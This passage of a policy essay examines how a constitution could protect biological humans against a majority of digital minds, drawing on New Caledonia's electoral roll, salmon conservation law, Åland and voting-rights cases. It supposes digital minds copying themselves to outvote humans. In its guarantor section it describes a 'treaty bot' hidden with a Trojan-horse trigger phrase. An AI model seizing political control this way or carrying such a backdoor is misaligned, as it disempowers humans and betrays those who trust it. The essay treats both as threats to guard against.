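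Continued protection matters even more when the dispute is about a ban on killing. If a court wrongly lets a person keep her share of a fund for a year, the state can recover the money, but nothing can undo a killing. The constitution should therefore make protection automatic until the final judgment, rather than let each judge decide whether a case is urgent enough.

A right to sue lets members enforce the other safeguards. It works best if the court examines the facts afresh, as the court did for Terrazas after the State Department had ruled against him. But individual suits are too slow when a general law excludes many people at once. If a new evidence rule excluded 1.1 billion people and the courts decided 10,000 cases a day, the last plaintiff would wait about 300 years. Newborns and people in comas also cannot sue for themselves. The right should therefore extend to relatives and independent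 organisations, and allow one case to settle the status of a whole group. It would still not protect anyone against a lawful change of the definition, because the court would have to apply the new one.

### Making the voters share the cost

The safeguards so far restrict what a majority may do. A constitution can also make narrowing less attractive, starting with the class's own members. In the earlier class of seven, who shared 280 a year, four members could expel the other three and raise their own income from 40 to 70 each. If each expelled member took her share out of the fund, the four would still get 40 each. They would gain no income by expelling anyone, and a digital majority could no longer buy their votes with other members' money.

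Penalizing the digital majority is harder, because a fine paid from public revenue would be tiny for each voter if a trillion digital minds shared it. A better method is to tie the two groups' rights together, so that any test, standard of proof or ground for suspension that applies to humans also applies to digital minds' right to vote. If the legislature excluded humans who scored below 85 on a test, outdated digital minds that scored below 85 would lose their votes as well. Every digital mind that expected newer designs to overtake it would then have a reason to oppose the law.

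Such a rule could be decisive if, as supposed earlier, half of the digital minds have no strong view and go along with whatever is lawful, since even a modest risk to themselves might lead them to oppose a redefinition. It would not prevent narrowing through tests that digital minds pass easily. A limit on artificial parts in a biological brain, for example, would not affect them because they have no biological brain. The rule would also discourage good-faith corrections, though a non-removal rule would leave few legitimate reasons to narrow the class.

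### When a person may leave

A non-removal rule still lets people give up their protected status by choice, so a hostile majority has an incentive to pressure or trick them into doing so. Terrazas renounced his US citizenship in an application for a certificate of Mexican nationality, and Mexican law required the renunciation. A law protecting humans could require a separate declaration before an independent official, which would at least show that the person knew what she was signing.

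Consent can be informed without being free. A reasonable test is whether a person who refuses is as well off, and has the same rights, as if nobody had made the offer. Reserving medical licences for non-members fails this test, because a doctor who refuses to give up membership loses her profession. An offer of twenty years' income passes if the woman who receives it already has enough to live on. If the government first cut her income, the comparison has to use her position before the cut. The government should also have to prove that consent was free, because it knows far more than she does about why it made the offer. This would reverse the rule in *Terrazas*.

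A waiting period protects people whose difficulties are temporary. If someone who has lost her job has a one-in-five chance of finding another each month, she has about a 93 per cent chance of finding one within twelve months, so a one-year wait would outlast most such emergencies. It would do little for someone whose poverty was permanent, or whom the government could keep poor for more than a year.

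A right of return helps those people too, provided that it has no conditions. The Board of Immigration Appeals (1978) held that a person's renunciation of American citizenship was valid even though it left the person stateless. A right of return would have made that mistake reversible. It also removes most of the value of buying renunciations, since few governments would pay twenty years' income for a renunciation that the seller could reverse the next day. If the law required sellers to repay the money first, those who had spent it would be unable to return.

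A member should be able to renounce her vote and her share of the fund, but not her protection under the ban on killing, because a right of return can't help her once she has been killed. She also should not be able to renounce anything on behalf of her children.

### A combined clause

The following text combines these safeguards and would replace the model clause's vague definition of "human":

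> a. Every member remains a member, whatever any later law says about who is human. Nobody may suspend a membership, and the only ground for cancelling one is the member's own fraud, proved within ten years of registration.
> b. A child is a member if either parent is or ever was a member, or if a member gave birth to the child. Genetic changes and the method of birth make no difference.
> c. A birth record, a genetic relationship to a member or credible testimony is enough to prove membership.
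> d. Courts presume that anyone with a living human body is a member. Anyone who denies this must provide clear and convincing evidence, and every protection continues until the final judgment.
> e. Members, their relatives and independent organisations may sue on behalf of one person or a whole group.
> f. After a year's wait, a member may give up her vote and her share, but nothing else. She may take them back at any time without conditions. The state must prove that she consented freely, and other members do not receive her share.

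The table shows which paragraphs stop each kind of narrowing.

| Kind of narrowing | Living members | Newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ability, or limits on implants | a | b |
| Suspension during a coma or cryopreservation | a | a, from birth |
| Demands for more proof | c, d | c, d |
| Repeated checks with occasional errors | a, d | a, d |
| Limits on edits or descent | a | b |
| Paid or pressured renunciation | f | b, because a former member's child still qualifies |

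Paragraph e supports all the others, because a right that nobody can enforce in court depends on the goodwill of officials. The text omits the rule that ties humans' rights to those of digital minds, because that rule would have to be part of the general law on voting. The rule would add a political obstacle to the legal ones, and would matter most if the majority found a way to amend the clause.

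"Parent" is the word in the text most vulnerable to reinterpretation. If it means only a genetic parent, a court could exclude a child whose genome a laboratory assembled from scratch, unless a member of the protected class gave birth to the child. A broader definition that includes anyone who creates a new mind and takes responsibility for it would protect the child, but it would also support the claim of a digital mind whose human designer calls herself its mother.

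## Safeguards against dilution

Even if a constitution makes it almost impossible to expel members of the protected class, newcomers can still dilute their protection. Refusing all newcomers would prevent this, but it would also exclude uploads with a good claim to be the people they remember being. The alternative is to admit newcomers on terms that preserve the original members' protection. Those terms have to differ for money, votes and the right to life, because newcomers weaken each in a different way.

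### Payments that newcomers cannot shrink

Under the model clause, eight billion humans share 1 per cent of public revenue. The simplest remedy is to promise each member a fixed amount, so that each admission raises the total bill without reducing existing payments. But if the amount equals a human's original share, a class of 800 billion would use up all public revenue. In the monthly doubling example, the class reaches that size in less than twenty months.

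The table compares five rules after twenty months, when about 1.05 trillion uploads have joined. It assumes no revenue growth, which is pessimistic because uploads may pay taxes.

| Rule | What a human receives, compared with before | Cost as a share of public revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed fund, shared equally | 0.8% | 1% |
| The same fixed amount for every member | 100%, until the money runs out | 132% |
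| An amount based on need | 100% | 2.1% |
| A deposit for every newcomer | 100% | 1%, plus the deposits |
| A separate fund for the original members and their descendants | 100% | 1%, plus whatever uploads receive |

The rule based on need would be affordable at first because of the earlier assumption that an upload can live on 1/120 of what a human needs. Seven months later, there would be 134 trillion uploads, and the payments would come to 141 per cent of revenue. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal safety net would soon depend on regulating reproduction.

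One way to regulate admission is to require whoever wants a newcomer admitted to pay a deposit into the fund equal to one existing member's share. If the fund owns assets worth $10,000 per member, admitting a trillion uploads costs $10 quadrillion, and the admissions don't reduce the amount per member. The deposit should consist of the same kinds of assets the fund already holds, because a government that controls the currency could otherwise print the money. A deposit would be unfair to a penniless upload with a good claim, but the treasury could pay it for him. The voters who admitted him would then bear the cost instead of passing it to the humans. Children born to members could join free, since human births cannot double the class in a month.

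A promise of money could also lose value if digital minds bid up the price of energy or land. A guarantee of enough food, housing and power to keep a human body healthy would hold its value better.

### Votes for the founding roll, or for each line of copies

Payment cannot restore a lost majority, so a veto needs a different safeguard. The constitution could reserve the veto for people on the founding roll and their descendants. A trillion uploads could then have a right to life, an income and a vote in general elections, but no say in whether humans veto a land law.

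This would also stop each group of newcomers from voting to admit the next. In the earlier example of a class of 100, only the original members would vote. They would admit the uploads by 65 to 35 and then refuse the copies by 60 to 40, so members who want uploads but not copies would no longer have a reason to keep both out.

Another possibility is to give one vote to each line of copies, meaning a person and everyone who descends from a scan of her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. They also point out that limiting the political power of illegal copies would reduce the incentive to make them.

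If a person and her copies share one vote, the effect depends on who casts it. Suppose Ann has a thousand copies. If the group decides by majority, the copies take over her vote. If each member casts an equal fraction, Ann keeps about a thousandth of the vote, even if a thief made the copies without her knowledge. It would be safer to let Ann keep the whole vote while she is alive and name the copy who will inherit it.

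Counting lines works for uploads because every line begins with a human, and the number of humans is limited. It does not work for designed minds, since a company could start a new line by changing a few settings. Even among uploads, it only slows a takeover. If the biological population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, 100 million die each year. If all of them continue as uploads, the uploads hold half the votes after 80 years and two thirds after 160. That is much better than thirteen months, but a founding roll with a rule that uploads cannot inherit votes would last longer.

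### Asking the members first

Newcomers should be able to join only if the existing members agree, whatever the newcomers would receive. The Sámi Parliament had no power to refuse when a Finnish court enlarged its electoral roll. The vote should belong to those on the founding roll, for the reason given above, and each vote should cover only one kind of newcomer.

Each consent should also set a maximum number of newcomers. If members agree to admit "uploads" when only a million exist, they may have agreed to admit a trillion. With a ceiling of 80 million, or one upload for every hundred humans, they would have to vote again after about six months. A ceiling also makes their consent harder to buy. The first 80 million uploads would reduce each human's share of a fixed fund by only about 1 per cent, so a small cash bonus for voting yes might seem worth taking. It would seem much less attractive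 if the ballot paper showed the final number of newcomers.

Members could use the same power to shut out people who plainly belong, which is one of the conflicts between safeguards considered later.

### New Caledonia's closed electoral roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific with about 265,000 inhabitants, has used a closed electoral roll for local elections for almost twenty years. The Indigenous Kanak are less than half of the population and have good historical reasons to fear that settlers will outvote them. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, explicitly recommended in a circular that outsiders be settled there to counter demands for independence, according to Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : attirer de nouveaux habitants, enjeu économique et politique* (2026). Accords in 1988 and 1998 restricted the vote in certain elections so that new arrivals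 could not determine the territory's future.

The second of these, the Nouméa Accord, led to three electoral rolls, which Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026) describes. The general roll is for French presidential and parliamentary elections, European elections and municipal elections. A restricted roll was used for the three independence referendums held between 2018 and 2021. The special provincial roll is for elections to the three provincial assemblies, some of whose members also form the Congress, which passes local laws. AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) explains that this roll has been frozen since 2007 and admits only people who settled before 1998 and their descendants.

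By early 2026, New Caledonia's provincial roll left out an estimated 37,492 French citizens who were on the general roll, or 14 per cent of the population and about one in six registered voters. They included 10,575 people born in the territory who could not register or had chosen not to. Of these, 4,145 were Kanak, the people the closed roll was meant to protect.

#### From the riots to a partial opening

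In 2024 the French government tried to amend the constitution to admit people who had lived in New Caledonia for at least ten years. Fourteen people died in riots that broke out that May and caused more than €2 billion in damage. The violence also destroyed 13,500 jobs, according to Tahiti Infos. The government later abandoned the bill.

It then tried to negotiate. At Bougival, near Paris, politicians from both sides signed a draft in July 2025 that would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic, with its own nationality. The draft would also have given the mostly anti-independence Southern Province more seats in the Congress. Conflits' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : bilan des élections provinciales* (2026) says it would have opened the roll more widely too. The signatories had promised only to recommend the text to their supporters, and the FLNKS, the main pro-independence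 coalition, formally rejected it. On 2 April 2026 the National Assembly rejected the constitutional bill based on the draft by 190 votes to 107, without debate.

French courts had ruled that the provincial elections, already postponed three times, could not be delayed any longer. The FLNKS wanted to keep the frozen roll. The Loyalists, who want New Caledonia to remain French, wanted the widest possible electorate and opposed a compromise that would add only people born there. The French Parliament adopted that compromise on 20 May. It used an organic law, which ranks below the constitution, and the Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, as Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reports.

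According to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026), 10,519 natives joined the roll. They made up about 5 per cent of the final roll of 192,584, the total given in the same newspaper's *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (2026). Tahiti Infos' *En Nouvelle-Calédonie, un paysage politique recomposé avant le scrutin du 28 juin* (2026) puts more than 9,200 of them in the Southern Province, where they were about 7 per cent of the electorate.

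The vote on 28 June was calm, with about 2,400 police and gendarmes deployed. *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia's provincial elections* (Decloitre, 2026) gives the Loyalists and their allies 24 of the 54 seats in the Congress, the pro-independence parties 26, and a centrist party based in the Wallisian community the remaining four. Conflits judged that the balance had hardly changed. We cannot tell how the natives voted from these results, because many other voters had left the territory since 2024 and both camps had reorganised.

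By late November 2026 there was still no agreement on the territory's future. Talks will not resume before the French president's term ends in 2027. The minister for overseas territories, Naïma Moutchou, told parliament that this did not mean "statu quo" and proposed further changes to the organic law (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes, *Avenir institutionnel*, 2026). The FLNKS is backing the presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whose party wants independence on 1 January 2028, according to DNC's *Présidentielle 2027 : comme un air de référendum*.

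#### For and against a closed roll

The argument for the Kanak begins with who is deciding what. New Caledonia is on the United Nations list of non-self-governing territories, so its people have yet to settle whether it should be a separate country. If the administering state can add voters until they prefer its answer, the choice means little. The numbers need not be large. Suppose the 13,790 excluded residents with ten years' residence had joined the roll in 2026. If seats had followed numbers exactly, they would have been worth three or four of the 54 seats in the Congress, where the two main camps are two seats apart. (This ignores turnout and the division into provinces.)

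The argument for equal suffrage is that people should have a say in the laws they live under. Someone who moved to New Caledonia in 1999 at the age of twenty still cannot vote for the Congress after 27 years of paying taxes there. Until 2026 her children could not either, even if they had never lived anywhere else. The original reason for excluding her also weakens over time, because she might have been part of a settlement policy in 1999 but may have no other home now. Conflits points out that the provinces where the independence movement is strong have more seats than their populations justify, so the closed roll is not the Kanak parties' only protection.

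Local opinion lies between these positions. Devpolicy Blog cites research by Anthony Tutugoro of the University of New Caledonia in which many people were open to some reform. Extending the vote to all French nationals was the least popular option, with 25 per cent in favour and 63 per cent against.

A closed roll is easiest to defend when it decides only the matters on which the group needs protection. Kanak voters have a strong claim to a decisive voice on sovereignty, but it is harder to see why a resident of 27 years should have no vote on school budgets. New Caledonia's provincial roll covers both, because voters on it elect a Congress that also passes ordinary local laws. The model clause avoids much of this problem by limiting the humans' veto to the Earth's surface and the clause itself. That limit would be necessary because, after twenty months, there would be 131 uploads outside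 the founding roll for every human on it, compared with about one excluded voter for every five on New Caledonia's roll.

The 2026 opening of the roll also suggests how a roll can change without losing its purpose. Parliament admitted people with a tie that nobody could acquire by moving there for an election, and some of them belonged to the protected group. For humans, the closest equivalent would be to let one upload keep the place of the person who was scanned. Ten years' residence is a different kind of tie, because a government could encourage settlement now and wait for the settlers to qualify.

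Closing an electoral roll does not end disputes about newcomers if people expect it to reopen. In November 2026 New Caledonia's government considered exempting wealthy retired immigrants from some taxes for fifteen years, and the Southern Province put up 300 advertising posters in the Paris metro. The tax plan might attract 500 to 1,000 people in its first few years, none of whom could vote for the Congress under the present rules. Pro-independence politicians opposed the plan because of inequality and house prices. Pro-independence politicians in the Southern Province also demanded a halt to the advertising until the territory's future was settled.

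### A separate right to life

Votes and payments are not what uploads need most. The constitution can protect their lives without changing what "killing" means for everyone else if it uses separate wording:

> Nobody may kill a biological human, even if a scan or copy of her exists. Nobody may delete, edit or copy an upload without his free consent. No court may use the second rule to weaken the first.

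This safeguard blocks the argument that a woman with a stored brain scan has lost nothing if somebody shoots her. A court can still decide that an upload survives a move between computers, but that decision would apply only to uploads.

Separate wording does not increase the supply of fuel or detectives, but the law could reduce conflicts over them. It could reserve fuel for hospitals and for data centres in advance, so that nobody has to choose between them during a blackout like the one described earlier. It could also guarantee a separate budget and a minimum standard for investigating human deaths.

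Somebody must also check whether the guarantee is working, and an average over the whole class could mislead. Suppose uploads are 99.2 per cent of all murder victims, and the police solve 90 per cent of murders of uploads but only 10 per cent of murders of biological humans. The overall rate is 89 per cent, which looks excellent. The law should require separate figures for biological humans, even if everyone belongs to the same protected class.

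### Salmon and the separate count

American conservation law has already had to decide how to protect an original population after newcomers join it. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species in danger of extinction and lets the government treat a "distinct population segment" of a species as a species in its own right. The National Marine Fisheries Service applies this provision to groups of Pacific salmon that breed largely apart from others and form an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy.

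Many of these groups include fish from hatcheries. Staff take eggs from females that return from the sea, fertilise them and later release the young, most of which migrate as wild fish do. Hatchery fish can rebuild a failing population, but they can also eat young wild fish, compete with them for food, spread disease and reduce genetic diversity by interbreeding.

In 1998 the National Marine Fisheries Service listed the coho salmon of the Oregon coast as threatened. It accepted that nine hatchery populations belonged to the same unit as the wild fish, but it listed only the wild ones. As a result, two genetically identical salmon could swim in the same stream and only one would have legal protection. In *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), a federal district court in Oregon set the listing aside, holding that the agency had to list a whole unit or none of it.

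The ruling exposed wild salmon to dilution. Hatchery fish could make up as much as 87 per cent of the coho spawning naturally in that unit. Suppose a unit is safe with 10,000 fish, and it has 2,000 wild fish and 13,000 hatchery fish. If the agency counts all 15,000, it finds no danger and does not list the unit, even if the wild fish are dying out.

The agency responded with a new policy, published in the Federal Register (2005). Hatchery fish belong to a unit if they differ genetically from the local wild fish no more than fish within the unit differ from one another, and any listing of the unit includes them. But when the agency estimates the risk of extinction, it considers hatchery fish only for what they contribute to self-sustaining wild populations. Many people had read an earlier draft to mean that a unit could be healthy even if all its fish lived in hatcheries. The agency replied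 that this would not satisfy the Act and changed the wording.

In the example, the agency would now assess the condition of the 2,000 wild fish. The other 13,000 would matter only if they helped or harmed the wild fish. Releasing another million hatchery fish would not by itself remove the wild population's protection, because that protection depends on the condition of the wild fish, not the size of the unit. A guarantee for humans could work the same way. If the law requires that no biological human receive less than a stated amount, or that the police solve a stated share of murders of biological humans, admitting a trillion uploads does not change whether the government has met that standard.

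#### What the courts accepted

Two opposing groups challenged the policy. Conservationists wanted the agency to put hatchery fish in a separate unit. Builders, farmers and water users argued that the agency had to treat all fish in the same unit alike. In *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009), the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that deciding which fish belong to a unit is a neutral question of definition, and that the threat from hatchery fish matters only when the agency decides whether the unit is in danger. The Act did not require the agency to treat every fish in a unit equally. The earlier Oregon ruling required the agency to list the whole unit, but did not stop it from considering wild and hatchery fish separately beforehand.

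That reasoning answers the common worry that admitting uploads would dilute everyone else's protection. A court can decide honestly that an upload is human without also deciding that he counts equally towards every guarantee. If admission automatically caused dilution, judges who wanted to prevent it would be under pressure to deny that uploads were human, whatever the evidence.

The reason for protecting the original separately may also carry over. Legal Planet's *Ninth Circuit upholds steelhead listing* (2010) discusses a later case about steelhead and rainbow trout. The two belong to one species and interbreed, but only steelhead migrate to the sea. Experts had told the agency that steelhead easily give rise to populations of rainbow trout but that the reverse does not happen easily, so if the steelhead disappeared, the migrating form might be gone for good. Legal Planet defends separate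 treatment on this ground and argues for a similar distinction between hatchery and wild salmon. Humans and uploads might have the same asymmetry, because a society that could scan brains could make uploads from biological humans but might have no way to turn an upload back into a biological human.

#### Two leaks in the count

The same litigation shows how a separate count can fail. In 2004 the agency added hatchery fish to the unit of steelhead in the upper Columbia River. Partly for that reason, it then downgraded the unit from "endangered" to the less protected category "threatened". The district court thought the agency should have judged the danger to the unit by its wild fish alone. The Ninth Circuit upheld the agency's decision because the downgrade had some scientific support and judges should defer to an agency's expertise.

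The downgrade may not have been a mistake. The number of steelhead born in the wild had risen since 1997, partly because of the hatcheries. But the policy let officials count the benefits they expected hatchery fish to bring to the original population, and such predictions are easy to exaggerate. A digital majority could similarly argue that humans need a smaller guarantee because uploads have made the economy richer. The constitution should therefore require the government to measure what humans receive, and not to count benefits that have not yet reached them.

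Dilution can also come through descent. The agency counts the offspring of hatchery fish as wild if they hatch in a river. Suppose hatchery fish make up 87 per cent of the spawning fish, mate at random and breed as successfully as the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the next generation would have two parents born in the wild, but the whole generation would count as wild. Hatchery fish actually breed less successfully, so the true effect is smaller. A count of humans could change just as quickly if it included every child whom an upload commissioned from a laboratory. The count should follow descent from the founding roll and not just the place or manner of birth.

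### Would separate clauses create a caste?

Salmon in the same protected unit do not all get the same protection. Hatcheries clip a small fin on some of their fish, and for units listed as threatened, the rules let people catch the clipped fish but not the others. The Ninth Circuit compared this to pruning some branches so that the rest of a tree can grow. Nobody should treat uploads that way, and critics can reasonably fear that separate clauses could lead to it. Laws that segregated railway carriages in the United States also promised "separate but equal" treatment. Once uploads have their own clause, a legislature can weaken it without affecting anyone else. This would harm even people who had the same protection as other humans until they were uploaded in hospital.

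The best reply to the objection that separate rules would make uploads a caste is that a caste is a group that others hold down, and different rules do not always do that. Bostrom and Shulman, who want to prevent such a caste, still list several reasons to treat beings of equal moral status differently, including different interests, a promise made to one of them, and an overriding practical need. All three apply here. Uploads have a distinct interest in not being copied or edited in secret, which a clause written for biological humans would not protect. The humans on the founding roll shared political power in return for certain guarantees. Equal shares and votes for every copy would let anyone with enough hardware take over the fund and the veto. Uploads would also vote in general elections as part of the digital majority, whereas the members of a caste usually cannot change the laws that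 bind them.

This reply supports restrictions on shares and votes, because copying needs to be limited, but it gives no reason to protect a copy's life less well. It also does not apply to the man in the hospital if he has no copies and his biological original is dead, so in that case he should inherit his original's place on the roll, including the vote. The promise to the founding members binds those who made it, but it cannot cancel what either party owes to a third, such as an upload who did not yet exist when it was made.

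A digital majority would not guarantee the safety of uploads either. Uploads might be a small minority among designed minds that have never been human. A single upload on a company's computer could also be helpless even if digital minds held every seat in parliament. The clause on deleting and editing uploads should therefore be as hard to amend as the clause on killing humans, and the state should have to enforce both.

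Even entrenching both rights to life equally does not settle the hardest case. If the reserves run out and a hospital can save either one patient or ten uploads, two separate rights to life do not determine whom it should save. A rule that always favoured the patient would be difficult to justify to the ten uploads. But if the hospital always saved the larger group, biological humans would lose almost every time.

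## Protecting the definition itself, and where the safeguards conflict

A constitution can forbid expulsions and reserve votes for the founding roll, but these safeguards last only while the majority cannot rewrite them or redefine their terms. The original model clause is weak against both. Paragraph 5 requires nine-tenths of all voters and a majority of humans to amend the protections, but paragraph 4 leaves the meaning of "human" to ordinary law, which a simple majority can change.

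### Entrenching the definition

The obvious fix is to write the full definition into the constitution and make it as hard to change as the protections. Åland, the self-governing Finnish islands, comes close to this. Only people with regional citizenship may vote for the islands' parliament, and others need an exemption to own land or run a business there, according to Nordic Co-operation's *Åland regional citizenship*. The rules for this status are in the Autonomy Act, which Finlex publishes in English. Any change to the Act needs the consent of Åland's legislature, as mentioned earlier. It must also follow the procedure for constitutional amendments, as Åland Living's *Autonomy and demilitarisation* explains. Finland therefore cannot change who counts as an Ålander by ordinary statute, although it can change who counts as a Sámi voter that way.

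An ordinary law could narrow even this definition. According to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*, a child acquires the status at birth if either parent has it, while an immigrant needs Finnish citizenship, five years' residence and adequate Swedish. Finland's parliament decides by ordinary law who can become a Finnish citizen, so it could shut out immigrants whom the islanders would welcome. An entrenched definition of "human" would have the same weakness if it referred to a "registered birth" or a "licensed clinic", because an ordinary law could change what those terms cover.

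A majority can also attack the amendment rule. Paragraph 5 protects neither itself nor paragraph 4. If a simple majority can change the rest of the constitution, it can lawfully repeal paragraph 5 first and then the ban on killing. Constitutional lawyers call this a double amendment, and Portugal has carried one out. Its 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, made the collective ownership of major industries unamendable. In 1989 parliament removed that principle from the list of unamendable ones, and privatisation followed.

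In *The Structure of Constitutional Amendment Rules*, Albert (2014) calls these rules the gatekeepers of the constitutional text and notes that most constitutions entrench them. The model clause could entrench its own amendment rule by making paragraph 5 apply to itself as well as to paragraphs 1 to 4. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai argues that courts should read a ban on amendment as protecting itself even if the drafters forgot to say so, because the ban would otherwise be pointless. However, this reading would help humans only if judges accepted it.

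#### Getting round an entrenched rule

A written rule restricting amendment is not always enough. New Mexico's constitution describes the ordinary method of amendment in one section and says in another that only a convention may change that section. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes how an ordinary amendment in 1964 limited the legislature's business in even-numbered years to a short list of subjects, which did not include constitutional amendments. The attorney general concluded that this had changed the protected section, although nobody had held a convention. His successor thought the section had always restricted the proposal of amendments to odd-numbered years. Yet when the legislature proposed eight amendments in 1970, the second attorney general doubted that a court would strike them down if the voters approved them.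 He also ruled that an ordinary amendment could repeal the requirement for a convention. Suber suggests that the 1964 change may have succeeded because it was indirect and few people noticed or cared. An amendment about parliamentary timetables could weaken the protection of humans with just as little notice.

In South Africa, a determined government got round a voting-rights clause that an ordinary majority could not amend. The South Africa Act of 1909 required two-thirds of both houses of parliament, sitting together, to take the vote from non-white men in the Cape or to change that requirement. In 1951 the government used ordinary majorities to remove Coloured voters (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) from the common roll. Four of them sued. According to a survey by the South African Institute of Race Relations (SAIRR), a Cape Town court dismissed the case because it felt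 bound by a 1937 judgment, but the country's highest court reversed that judgment in March 1952 and ruled for the voters.

The government responded by enlarging the highest court from five judges to eleven for cases about the validity of statutes, according to a Truth Commission report in the South African History Archive. It also enlarged the Senate, filled the new seats with supporters and obtained its two-thirds majority in 1956. (The report says the Senate grew from 48 members to 49, but the Senate Act of 1955 provided for 89.) The enlarged court upheld the result.

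Nobody changed the two-thirds rule until the government could satisfy it. But ordinary law fixed the number of senators and judges, so a simple majority could use its control over those numbers to get a two-thirds majority. Digital minds could do this more easily, because they can create voters by copying themselves. Once there are 72 billion of them, they make up nine-tenths of the electorate on their own. The only part of paragraph 5 that then restrains them is the requirement that a majority of humans consent, so the constitution has to fix who gives that consent, who counts the votes and how many judges hear disputes.

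Another constitutional principle could override even that requirement. New Mexico required approval from three-quarters of voters statewide and two-thirds in each county to amend four sections that secured voting and education rights for Spanish speakers. Suber reports that the state's supreme court struck down the county requirement because it violated the principle of one person, one vote. A rule that let a majority of eight billion humans block a trillion digital minds would violate that principle far more seriously. The clause should therefore state that it prevails over any general guarantee of equality.

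#### How much to entrench

Entrenching every detail would preserve the drafters' mistakes along with their protections. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, favour making most provisions fairly easy to change and reserving stronger entrenchment for certain articles or principles. Membership rules are hard to sort this way. Rules of evidence look like technical detail, but in the earlier example a demand for three documents excluded 1.1 billion people.

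Allowing ordinary law to make membership in the protected class easier to prove, but not harder, would prevent this kind of narrowing. It would also allow dilution, because the legislature could accept a digital mind's unsupported claim that its mother was human. A safer rule would require a full amendment to tighten the rules of evidence and a vote of those on the founding roll to relax them.

### Who interprets the clause

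Courts can change what a clause means without amending it. If a court's nine judges are drawn at random from eight billion humans and a trillion digital minds, there is a 93 per cent chance that none of them is human. The nine might still be fair, since judges from a majority have often ruled for minorities. But they might all assume that how a mind functions is enough to make it human, and never hear a colleague disagree.

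Reserving four of the court's nine seats for humans would ensure that the human view was heard, but the other five judges could still outvote them. If humans held five seats, they could refuse to admit anyone new to the protected class, and might even expel its weaker members if the rest stood to gain. It would be better to give humans and the digital majority half of the seats each, and to require a majority within each half before the court changes anybody's status, so that a disagreement between the halves leaves existing members protected and outsiders excluded.

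Who chooses the human judges also matters, because a digital legislature could appoint the humans most willing to agree with it. Nationalia describes the Åland Delegation as a joint committee of Ålanders and Finns that mainly gives advice but can decide certain administrative matters. The Delegation does not decide who belongs, but each side's own institutions choose two of its members, and the chair is appointed separately.

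#### Outside guarantors

Åland also had a guarantor outside Finland. Most of its people wanted to rejoin Sweden after the First World War, but in 1921 the League of Nations left the islands under Finnish rule. In return, Finland had to protect their Swedish language, culture and autonomy, and the League was to oversee the arrangement. The League dissolved in 1946, which raised the legal question of whether the 1921 agreement still binds Finland. Scarpulla (2002) devotes part of a chapter to this question in *Constitutional Framework for the Autonomy of Åland*.

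The islands' autonomy continued after the League ended, probably because their parliament had gained a veto and Sweden remained interested in what happened to them. Humans should likewise not rely on a guarantor alone. If digital minds were the majority in every country, the best guarantors might be several digital states that distrusted one another, since each would gain by exposing a rival's breach.

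#### Building a guarantor

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people could instead build a guarantor called a "treaty bot", an AI designed to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who distrust each other might build one together, in a form that both can understand.

Bostrom and Shulman warn that this fails if one party cannot detect a subtle flaw, or "Trojan horse", that the other has hidden. Humans negotiating with more capable digital minds would be in that position. A bot might protect them for forty years, then stop when a particular phrase appeared in a statute. Exact copies would not help, because every copy would have the same flaw.

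More inspectors would help only if they worked independently. If twenty independent teams each have a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 64 per cent. But if they all use the same checking software, they may all miss it.

The parties could also swap roles, so that the less capable one designs the bot and the more capable one inspects and accepts it. Humans would then have no reason to fear a trap from the other side. But this fails if humans can't design a good enough bot, and Bostrom and Shulman think that many treaties would need one with at least human-level ability. Humans should therefore build any such bot early, before the gap in ability becomes too wide.

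They can also give it a smaller task, such as blocking the deletion of any name from the founding roll without that member's signature. A program could do this without a definition of a human, and people could check every line of it. It could not detect whether somebody had forced the member to sign, so a court would still have to decide that.

### Telling manipulation from honest change

Reviewers need a way to distinguish an attack on the class from an honest correction. American courts have looked at a change's purpose, its effect, or both. Two cases about city boundaries closely match narrowing and dilution.

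Tuskegee, Alabama, was a square until 1957, when the state legislature turned it into a figure with 28 sides. The new boundary removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters. In *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), the Supreme Court held that, if the plaintiffs proved these facts, the law violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race. The law did not mention race, but its effect was lopsided enough to prove its purpose without an admission from a legislator. A court could reason the same way if a limit on implants excluded 395 of 400 leaders of the human opposition and none of the government's human allies.

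Richmond, Virginia, instead added residents by annexing part of a neighbouring county in 1970. About 47,000 people lived there, of whom only about 1,600 were Black. The Black share of the city's population fell from 52 to 42 per cent. Voters across the whole city elected all nine council members, so a white majority voting as a bloc could now win every seat. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states, including Virginia, and their cities to prove that such changes had neither a discriminatory purpose nor a discriminatory effect.

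In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court considered the annexation's effect and purpose separately. It said the city could keep the new land if it elected its council by wards that gave Black voters fair representation within the enlarged city, even if they had less power than before. It also held that a city may not annex land in order to weaken Black voters, even if the effect is acceptable, and it sent the case back for a lower court to look for legitimate reasons for the annexation. Justice William Brennan dissented because he thought the record already showed that the negotiators had mainly wanted more white residents. The lower court later approved the annexation, and in 1977 the first ward elections gave the council a five-to-four Black majority.

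The Court's standard for effects worked tolerably well for a group that still made up 42 per cent of the city. It would be useless to humans who made up 0.8 per cent of the electorate, because their fair share of nine council seats would be less than a tenth of a seat. A reviewer should therefore compare what humans have before and after a change.

#### What *Callais* did to effect tests

In 1982 Congress amended section 2 of the Voting Rights Act so that plaintiffs could challenge an electoral rule because of its results, without proving intent. The Supreme Court sharply limited such challenges in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided 6–3 on 29 April 2026. After Black voters challenged Louisiana's 2022 congressional map, the state drew a new one with a second Black-majority district, and white voters challenged that map. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026)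 explains that the Court found the new map an unconstitutional racial gerrymander because section 2, under the Court's revised standards, had not required the second district.

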